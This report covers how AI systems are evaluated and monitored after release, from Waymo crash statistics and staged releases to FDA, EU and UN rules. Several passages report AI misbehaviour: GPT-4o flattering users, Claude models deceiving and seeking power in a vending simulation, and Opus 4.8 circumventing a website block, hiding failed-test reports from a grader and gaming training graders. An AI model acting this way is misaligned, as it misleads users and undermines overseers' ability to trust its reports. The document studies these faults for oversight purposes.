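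Reporting differs even when two sources seem to record the same event. Until 2025 companies had to report very minor contacts, and Teoh and colleagues judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes they reviewed were serious enough for a person to report. Counting only crashes after which a vehicle was towed doesn't make the sources comparable, because operators tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, although the automated car was usually the one that had been hit.

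Companies also describe similar events differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for "none" in Jang's data for 2021 to 2024 would return 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. The written accounts may also favour the company that wrote them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but a language model classifying the companies' accounts identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven.

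Lin and colleagues recommend choosing the claim first and then specifying the outcome, exposure and conditions needed to test it, preferably before deployment, because nobody can recover mileage that a company never recorded. They also describe a conflict of interest that is hard to avoid, since the operator has the best data and the most to gain from a good result. Waymo publishes the identification numbers of the crashes it counts, so outsiders can check them against the federal reports. But the mileage figures still come from Waymo, and the IIHS researchers had to rely on them too.

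### Records across versions

A track record also covers software that is no longer in use. Waymo combines the miles from all its software and hardware releases because splitting them would leave fewer crashes to analyse in each group.

The combined figure changes slowly because it is an average over all miles since deployment. In June, Waymo (2026) reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over more than 220 million miles to the end of March. Three months and about 51 million miles later, the figure was still 82 per cent. If the cars' injury crash rate had doubled during those three months, the combined figure would have fallen only to about 79 per cent. Judging a recent update therefore requires results for recent miles alone.

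How soon those results become informative depends on the failure. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). The table applies Kalra and Paddock's formula to a new release running on every car.

| Failure | Human rate, per million miles | Miles without a failure for 95% confidence | Time at 4 million miles a week |
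|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | Under 2 days |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 to 4 weeks |
| Death, at the 2013 national rate | 0.0109 | 275 million | 16 months |

A fleet won't have a perfect injury record and doesn't need one. At Waymo's average rate, a week of driving produces about three injury crashes, compared with 15 at the human rate, so the company could detect a severe decline in safety within days. A company that updates its software more than once every 16 months will never collect enough miles on a single version to assess its death rate, so it has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions still count.

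Waymo approves each update by testing it against set criteria before deployment and making a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than by relying on its track record. It uses results on the road to check this procedure. This evidence about the process is stronger than most because the releases that passed went on to do well. But a good process can still produce a bad version, a difficulty that the National Research Council's committee raised about software in general.

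Safety standards have *proven in use* rules for when a component's past record counts as evidence. IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics and software, lets a manufacturer use a component's service history in place of some evidence about its development. The history must come from the same version, used in sufficiently similar conditions. ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, also sets how many hours of service are needed. For the most critical functions, a component with no recorded incidents needs about 1.2 billion hours. By the zero-error calculation, that gives only 70 per cent confidence that the incident rate is at most one in a billion hours.

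If the manufacturer changes the component or uses it differently, it must analyse the change and show that safety is unaffected before relying on the old history. If it cannot, it must provide the usual development evidence for what has changed. For ordinary code, an engineer can often do this analysis by tracing which functions a change can reach. Retraining a neural network, however, may alter all its weights at once. Equal scores on a standard test can also hide different behaviour in unusual conditions, as they did for the fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. A developer who retrains a driving model therefore has to test the new version again, and can quickly show that it still avoids common crashes, but not that it still avoids the rarest ones.

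## Faults that came to light after release

A developer that updates a system every few weeks will never have a long track record for any one version, but it can limit how many people a bad version reaches. In a *staged release*, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users, called the *canary* group, compares its results with the old version's, and increases the share in steps if the results are good enough.

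The comparison is most useful if the developer assigns users to the two versions at random, which software companies call an *A/B test*. A news story or a fault elsewhere in the service could distort a before-and-after comparison, but in an A/B test it would affect both groups about equally. Unlike a silent trial, an A/B test also measures how people respond to the system, but it exposes some of them to the system's mistakes.

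Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day and users complain about 2 per cent of them. The developer sends 1 per cent of the conversations, or 1,000 a day, to a new version. If the new version's complaint rate is 3 per cent, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise within a day and a half, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise to 2.1 per cent would take about four months. A disastrous answer that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has an even chance of not appearing in the first week, but after full release it would occur about ten times a day.

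The developer should decide in advance which results will stop the release. It might withdraw the new version after a single severe failure, and otherwise expand it only if the complaint rate can't have risen by more than a tolerated amount. When the old version has far more traffic, the 95 per cent upper limit is roughly

upper limit on the rise = new rate − old rate + 1.645 × √(new rate × (1 − new rate) / n),

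where n is the number of conversations with the new version. If users complain about 2.1 per cent of 5,000 conversations, the limit is 0.43 percentage points. A developer that tolerates a rise of half a point can continue, and one that tolerates a fifth of a point has to wait.

A/B tests come late in the process, after cheaper checks with different blind spots.

| Stage | Faults it can detect | Faults it tends to miss |
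|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Worse results on tasks that somebody thought to test | Untested behaviour, and faults in the live software |
| Conversations with expert staff | Odd behaviour that nobody had defined beforehand | Rare faults |
| Pilot use by staff and partners | Faults in long, realistic tasks | Faults in kinds of use that the pilot users don't try |
| Small random share of users | Common faults that change what the developer measures | Rare or slow effects, and faults that users like |
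| Full release | Rare faults, and faults that affect small groups | Faults that nobody notices or reports |

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, because the updated model flattered users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks made before release. The company had run offline tests of mathematics, programming, conversation and personality, along with safety tests that focused mostly on malicious users. Staff who specialise in model behaviour had talked to the model, and a few users had tried it in an A/B test.

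The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert staff felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had no release test for flattery, even though its published rules for the model discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few people's impressions, and it released the update.

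OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the fault lasted about five days. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) confirms that users had complained before the withdrawal.

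OpenAI first said, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, it explained in more detail that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes, in what it calls an early assessment, that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

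The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval. The evaluation of the algorithm that used patients' costs to measure their needs had the same weakness, since evaluators also judged it by cost.

A slower release would have exposed fewer people over the weekend, but OpenAI might not have stopped it. The company already had favourable results from a small group, and a few more days of the same measurements could have been just as favourable.

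An ordinary offline test, however, could plausibly have caught the fault. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions 100 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, and counted how often each version praised the plan. If the old version did so 10 times and the new one 30 times, the difference would be more than three standard errors. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking releases based on expert impressions, even when the A/B results are good. An audit of the reward signals might also have revealed the risk, because one could easily guess that people sometimes vote for answers that agree with them, but it could not have shown how strongly the model would respond.

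### Three infrastructure faults in Claude

A few months later, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. The models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models.

| Fault | What happened | Began in 2025 | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 4 September, with the fix still spreading to some platforms two weeks later |
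| Corrupted output | Servers sometimes picked very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | 2 September |
| Token selection | Software sometimes discarded the most likely next token | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measurements. Its engineers also try the system themselves and release changes to small canary groups first. These checks did not stop the faults. Anthropic says the benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right answer.

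Users began to report bad answers in early August, but the reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. On 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers made the routing fault much worse. Complaints jumped, but engineers did not immediately connect the jump to the change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its public status log, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the routing fault began.

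The routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, which made it hard to detect from an overall score. Suppose Claude normally gets 10 per cent of test questions wrong, and 30 per cent when a request goes to the wrong server. The overall error rate would at first have risen to only 10.16 per cent, and a developer would have needed nearly 220,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. The error rate would then have been 13.2 per cent, and about 600 questions would have been enough. If the developer had tested each group of servers separately, a few dozen questions would have been enough to find the bad group at any time.

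Some users also had a much worse experience than the average, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages from the same user were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misdirected.

Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the bad answers they were trying to explain. The symptoms also differed between models and hardware platforms, which made the reports look contradictory.

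Earlier tests could plausibly have caught two of the three faults. A simple program can detect Thai characters in answers to English questions, and Anthropic has added such a check to its release process. Continuous tests on the live servers might have caught the routing fault, at least after 29 August, and the company plans to run them. The token-selection fault was much harder to find. An audit of Claude's training data or weights would not have found any of the three faults.

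### Tracing a fault to a change

The token-selection fault arose from an attempt to fix an earlier problem. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and other software then chooses among the likely ones. Claude is too large for one chip, so this software has to compare probabilities across many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that on Google's TPU chips it sometimes dropped the most likely token. Some steps calculated with more precision than others, so they could produce different results for which token was the most likely. The engineers added a workaround.

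In August 2025 they corrected the difference in precision and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which returned completely wrong results for some combinations of model and workload. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

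The engineers wrote a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs and gave correct results on ordinary processors. This was strong evidence that the fault lay in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. They replaced the approximate method with an exact one. The evidence was weaker for Sonnet 4, where they could not reproduce the fault and reversed the change as a precaution.

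When many changes might have caused a fault, engineers can find the right one by repeatedly halving the range they search. If 16 changes went out in sequence, they first test the version with only the first eight, and they find the faulty change in four rounds. But they need a test that shows the fault reliably. If the fault appears in one attempt out of 100, they need about 300 clean attempts to rule it out, as with the 300 error-free X-rays. The search can also point to the wrong change. In Anthropic's case it would have pointed to the August repair, although the underlying defect was older.

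Reversing a release stops the harm without identifying the cause. When OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o, it removed every change in the update at once. OpenAI suspects that the changes acted together, so testing each one alone would not be enough to find out which caused the flattery. It would have to train and test versions with different combinations of the changes, and even three changes make eight combinations.

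### Claude Opus 4.7 and its business training

The developer's evidence is most limited for the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, explains that Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting other AI agents that might try to exploit it. Anthropic found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and removed it for Opus 4.8.

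Ye and colleagues cite this system card when they say that the effect was found after deployment. But Anthropic does not say in its explanation when or how the effect was found, so readers can't tell how long the fault went unnoticed or whether real use revealed it. It was found no later than 28 May 2026, when Anthropic published the card.

The explanation appears in a discussion of Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Its maker, the testing company Andon Labs, had seen Opus 4.7 and two other Claude models deceive others and seek power in pursuit of profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, though it still joined price cartels, less often than its predecessors did. Anthropic also says that other recent system cards had discussed worrying behaviour in the simulation.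 It publishes a card with each major release, so it may have had some of this evidence before the public could use the models.

If so, Anthropic did not regard the evidence as a reason to hold Opus 4.7 back. At release, it called the model "largely well-aligned and trustworthy, though not fully ideal in its behavior", as quoted in Natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*.

Later results are consistent with Anthropic's explanation but don't prove it. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports substantially less misaligned behaviour, such as deception, than in Opus 4.7, and the new model was about a quarter as likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. But the two models may differ in many other ways. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of one model that differ only in the business exercises. Anthropic has not published such a test.

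The business training is also unlikely to be the only cause of such behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, tested less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, behaved more like the earlier models than Opus 4.8 had. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that, in August, Claude Opus 5 invented bids from suppliers while reaching a record average balance of $11,182.

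After the training was removed, the new model made less money. At the maximum effort setting, Opus 4.8 finished the year with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. At the lower "high" setting, it finished with $5,787, compared with $7,971. A buyer who looked only at profit would therefore have preferred Opus 4.7, despite its dishonesty. Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8's weaker bargaining and greater vulnerability to scams.

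A simulation that recorded how the model made its money could plausibly have exposed the fault before release. Reading the exercises probably would not have exposed it, because researchers are poor at predicting such side effects from data.

### Does use reveal faults and inspection explain them?

Only the Claude infrastructure faults clearly fit this pattern. Users noticed worse answers, and engineers found the cause by examining the software. Widespread use convinced OpenAI that GPT-4o had a problem, but OpenAI's staff had sensed one before release, and the company's explanation remains provisional. A simulation may have revealed the fault in Opus 4.7.

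Published incidents also make the pattern look stronger than it is, because they are a selected sample. A company's systems might develop 100 faults, of which tests catch 90 before release, users notice eight, and nobody ever notices two. If the company publishes only the faults that users noticed, readers will see eight faults found in use and none of the 90 found by testing. Companies also choose which incidents to describe and how much to disclose. Anthropic says it does not usually share so much technical detail.

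System cards describe some of the faults that developers found before release. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic's staff used it in their own work and ran tests on it, while an automated monitor checked most of this internal traffic. The monitor found that in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it checked, the model tried to get around a block on certain websites during a test. It also found a case in which a program kept rejecting the model's work because the last part of the session's record contained reports of failed tests. The model planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the old reports out of view.

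The best counterexample comes from Anthropic's inspection of Opus 4.8's training. The company sampled several hundred thousand records of the model's behaviour, had another model summarise them, and gave the most surprising ones to researchers. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, Opus 4.8 had reasoned about how to satisfy its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Sometimes it submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

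Here inspection revealed a possible fault, and Anthropic then tested whether it mattered. In the tests, Opus 4.8 showed less misconduct than earlier models, including fewer misleading claims of success. But another Claude model, asked by Anthropic to review a draft of its findings, pointed out that none of the tests specifically measured whether Opus 4.8 was gaming its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

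## How regulators combine the three kinds of evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves which checks to run on their models and how much to publish about the faults. In medicine, driving and banking, regulators make some of these decisions. The table compares the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for medical devices, the European Union's AI Act, a United Nations regulation on automated driving, and US guidance on banks' models.

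| Rules | Tests before use | Inspection of data and components | Monitoring in use | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, medical devices | Usually a comparison with a device already on the market | Recommended in guidance | Makers must report serious incidents; wider monitoring is mostly recommended | Binding law, with non-binding guidance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against measures and thresholds set in advance | Origin, labels, gaps and possible biases of the data; protection against tampered components | Collection and analysis of performance data throughout the system's life | Binding, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
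| UN Regulation No. 157, automated lane keeping | Track and road tests of the vehicle | Audit of the maker's design and safety management | Reports of critical incidents to the approval authority | In force since 2021 in countries that apply it |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Comparison of forecasts with results from a period not used to build the model | Review of design, data and assumptions, including those of purchased models | Regular checks that the model still works as intended | Non-binding, and since replaced |

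The differences partly reflect how soon anyone can count a system's failures. A radiologist can check a pneumonia result the same day, but a borrower may take years to default, so a bank has to judge a new lending model largely by its design. Fatal crashes are too rare to measure in a test drive.

### What the FDA requires before clearance

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. The maker has to show "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, but doesn't have to run a *prospective trial*, which enrols patients first and then records what happens to them. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence for one device can therefore pass to its successors. Suppose a pneumonia classifier misses 10 cases in 100, and reviewers accept as equivalent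 a successor that misses 2 more. After five such steps, a newly cleared classifier could miss 20. The FDA's separate pathway for novel devices, De Novo, requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness.

The amount of testing behind a clearance varies widely. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found a reported analysis of past cases for 68.6 per cent of the devices in that field and a formal clinical trial for 8.6 per cent. The other 22.8 per cent had no reported clinical testing and were cleared on the basis of their similarity to an earlier device. A buyer of one of those devices can't assume that anyone has measured its error rate on patients.

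Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for stronger evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Of those 34, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had been evaluated mainly on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices (0.3 per cent) were linked to a trial, compared with about 10 per cent of devices in other fields.

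Most of the trials were also small, with 25 of the 34 enrolling no more than 500 people. If 5 per cent of 500 patients have pneumonia, the trial includes 25 cases. Even if the software catches every case, the 95 per cent upper limit on its miss rate is about 11 per cent. The trial therefore could not support the hospital's claim that the software catches at least 90 of every 100 cases, unless the researchers had recruited extra patients with the disease. Only nine trials reported results for any subgroup of patients, and three of those reported results by race or ethnicity.

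These counts have weaknesses. The researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries of cleared devices, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance. They looked for studies of patient outcomes in PubMed, a database of medical research, so they would have found only published ones. They classify four of the 34 trials as retrospective in their own table, which leaves 30 prospective ones. They also note that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public can't see, so a lack of published evidence doesn't prove a lack of oversight.

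The figure of three concerns whether patients do better, and a device can be accurate even if no one has tested whether it helps patients. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect outcome. Such measures are suitable evidence for a claim about how often software detects pneumonia. For that kind of claim, it is more worrying that more than a fifth of the orthopaedic devices had no clinical testing.

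### Approving changes in advance

A maker that needed a new clearance for every update would either update rarely or spend much of its time on paperwork. To avoid this, the FDA can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes which changes the maker will make to the device and how it will assess them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The maker can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's final guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally enforceable.

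The seller of the pneumonia classifier might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release each new version only if it misses no more than 12 of 200 pneumonias. The FDA would then approve a test instead of a particular version, which makes the quality of the test crucial. The plan should therefore require fresh cases for each update, or limit how often the seller can reuse the same ones. Such a plan doesn't help with changes the seller doesn't make, such as a new mix of patients.

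The FDA has also drafted guidance on the whole life of an AI device. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the draft encourages developers to explain the model's design, validate it on representative populations, address bias and monitor for drift. This guidance comes closest to covering all three kinds of evidence, but it was still a draft when an FDA agenda listed it among the documents to finalise.

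### Monitoring in American hospitals

On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to measure how devices perform over time in clinical use. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable, budget or list of hospitals when he described the project in November, so it is still a plan and has produced no evidence yet. ECRI already had a network for reporting problems with medical devices, which it has opened to reports about AI and through which it has begun to receive them.

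Schabacker's advice to buyers combines the three kinds of evidence. He wants suppliers to disclose whose data they used, in something like a nutrition label, so that a hospital can see where it needs a local test. He doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each X-ray gives much protection. A hospital does not know what the requirement achieves unless it checks how often those clinicians catch the software's serious mistakes. He advises hospitals to decide who has the authority to switch a device off before they install it.

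The methods are less settled for systems that write text. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to regulate generative AI devices (Edwards, 2026, *FDA Seeks Input on GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Regulation*). A month later the FDA awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to develop a "jury" of language models that evaluates AI-written radiology reports, with a million examinations to test it on (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Radiologists will still have to check a random sample themselves, as people must with any AI grader.

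### Learner plates for medical AI in Britain

In September 2026 an independent commission set up by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) proposed a larger role for monitoring. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the recommendations. Under staged authorisation, a new model would first work under close supervision and strict limits, then receive fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in practice. The commission also wants monitoring throughout a device's working life, a public source of safety information on each device, and stronger enforcement powers for the regulator.

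The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October. *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026) reports that draft guidance on managing changes to devices is due in December 2026 and a full timetable by spring 2027. The recommendations are not binding until new rules follow.

Staged authorisation resembles the staged releases that software companies use, and the main limitation of both is the time it takes to collect rare cases. A department that takes 700 X-rays a week can collect 200 cases of pneumonia in about six weeks, but it would need about 55 years to collect 200 cases of a condition that appears on one X-ray in 10,000. For rare conditions, the regulator would have to combine results from many hospitals or rely on tests with stored images.

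HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 per cent of respondents to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules were sufficient. The 761 respondents had chosen to take part and may not represent everyone affected. Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, thinks the real test is whether the National Health Service has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. If a regulator accepts less evidence before release in return for more monitoring afterwards, and hospitals can't do that monitoring, patients are worse protected.

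### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires the three kinds of evidence for systems it classes as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A separate EU law already requires monitoring of medical devices.

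Article 10 requires developers to examine where their data came from, how people labelled them, what is missing, and what biases might affect people's safety or rights. They must also state what they assume the data measure. This duty could have exposed the fault in the American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need, because its developer would have had to write that assumption down. The data must be representative enough for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, free of errors. Sellers, who have voluntarily disclosed little about their data, would have to show this documentation to the authorities on request.

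Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the developer measured it, but the Act sets no minimum figure. On a careless reading of the rule, "94 per cent accurate" might be enough, but the hospital would learn no more from that than from the seller's original claim. The article also requires measures against tampering with training data and pretrained components, where appropriate. The work on undetectable backdoors showed that nobody can guarantee such measures will find every attack.

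Article 72 requires a plan for collecting and analysing data on performance after the system goes on sale. The developer is responsible, but much of the data will have to come from the organisations that use the system. For example, the developer of a system that detects pneumonia can't measure how many cases it misses unless hospitals send it the final diagnoses. How useful the monitoring is therefore depends on contracts and data systems that give the developer the actual outcomes as well as records of what its software did.

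For most systems in the listed fields, developers can assess their own compliance with the Act. Self-assessment costs less than an outside audit, and the developer knows the system best, but it leaves the same conflict of interest that led Brundage and colleagues to call for independent auditors of frontier AI companies.

### Automated cars and bank models

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane and distance automatically on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists. Approval authorities test the vehicle and audit the maker's safety management, including its analysis of what could go wrong. The audit is needed because the driving tests cover only a few situations. After approval, the maker must monitor the cars in service and report critical incidents, which can show whether it overlooked something.

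Countries in the same UN forum have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that follows this pattern. Such regulations bind only countries that choose to apply them, and the United States, where Waymo built its record, is not a party to the agreement that underlies them.

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance that divided model validation into a review of the model's design, continuing monitoring, and a comparison of its forecasts with what happened. They expected banks to have each model questioned by people who had not built it, and to validate purchased models even when the seller kept some details secret. Regulators have since replaced that guidance, but its three categories are still useful for organising evidence about AI. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its own model-risk principles, which also call for independent validation.

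Comparing forecasts with results is a good check on a model that predicts losses on existing loans, because the bank eventually learns every outcome. It is a weaker check on a model that decides who gets a loan, because the results leave out rejected applicants. Reviewers of the design therefore have to examine how the model treats those applicants.

### Are the methods ready?

Organisations may not yet know how to do the monitoring that some rules require. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report by Rao and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, which imposes no duties. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops attended by about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but they describe best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent".

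Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the organisation measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended |
| Operations | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system, and the quality of what they get |
| Security | Where attackers could exploit or misuse the system |
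| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and other rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people and society |

A performance claim mostly concerns functionality, but functional and operational problems overlap. The three faults in Claude's servers in 2025 began as operational problems and led to bad answers for users. If an organisation had separate teams monitoring functionality and operations, one team might see servers that appeared healthy while the other received complaints it couldn't explain.

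Workshop participants were mainly concerned with how to measure functionality, and lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. They also asked what level of performance to treat as normal and how far it could fall before somebody had to act. For compliance, the uncertainty was more about what to measure. A law can require a monitoring plan without providing the correct answers needed for comparison, and an organisation may instead measure whatever is easiest to count. Participants raised this danger, and one asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures.

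### Do the duties improve performance?

The evidence that these duties make AI systems work better is mostly indirect. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 FDA-cleared AI devices in which 6 per cent were associated with recalls, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. This suggests that reports from use reveal faults that clearance missed. But the analysis had no comparison group of similar devices that had faced stricter tests, so it can't show how many of those faults better testing would have prevented. A high recall rate can also mean that a regulator is good at finding faults.

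Waymo's low crash rate is no better evidence, because there is no comparable fleet whose operator did not have to report crashes. Companies that volunteer for stricter checks may also be more careful in other ways, so their better results would not show that the checks helped. Kim and colleagues' premise that good process leads to good systems is plausible, but it needs testing for regulators' checks as much as for anyone else's.

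Researchers could use the EU's staggered dates to test whether the duties work. They could choose some systems that come under the Act in December 2027 and similar ones that come under it eight months later, and measure the error rates of both groups from now until after the second date. They would have to start before the duties apply, because they couldn't recover a baseline afterwards. If the first group improved earlier, that would be some evidence that the duties worked. The comparison would be imperfect because the two groups do different jobs and developers may prepare early, but it would be much better than counting how many companies had filed a plan.

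### The cost objection

Developers and hospitals have good reason to worry about the cost of monitoring. If radiologists re-read 200 X-rays a week to monitor one classifier, at five minutes each, they would spend about 870 hours a year, or roughly half of one radiologist's working time. A hospital with 20 such systems would need ten radiologists just to check software, taking them away from patients. People at the NIST workshops said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that customers may not want to pay for it. One participant complained that approval for field studies could take months even when the studies were exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

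Hospitals could share the work. If 20 hospitals ran the same version and each re-read ten X-rays a week, together they would still re-read 200 a week, and each would spend about 43 hours a year. But if the error rate at one of them rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the combined rate would rise only to 5.75 per cent, and the group would probably not notice for a long time. Shared monitoring works well for detecting a bad update that affects every hospital, but each hospital would still need its own test at installation and after any major local change.

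Trials cost more, and developers have little financial reason to pay for them. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, investors in start-ups value clearance far more than evidence of benefit to patients, and insurers cover cleared devices whether or not such evidence exists. Requiring a trial for every device might drive out small companies and keep useful software from patients. Paying more for devices with good trial evidence would give developers a reason to run trials without banning other devices. Similarly, Harvey (2026) argues in *Sharp focus* that the shift towards monitoring devices in use will benefit patients and developers only if somebody enforces and funds it.

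Delay can also cause deaths. At the death rates in the electrocardiogram trial, keeping the software out of a hospital with 10,000 similar patients a year would lead to about 70 more deaths a year. But without that trial, no one would know that the software saves lives. A regulator could gather such evidence without withholding the software from everyone during the trial, by allowing it into some randomly chosen hospitals at once and into the others a year later.
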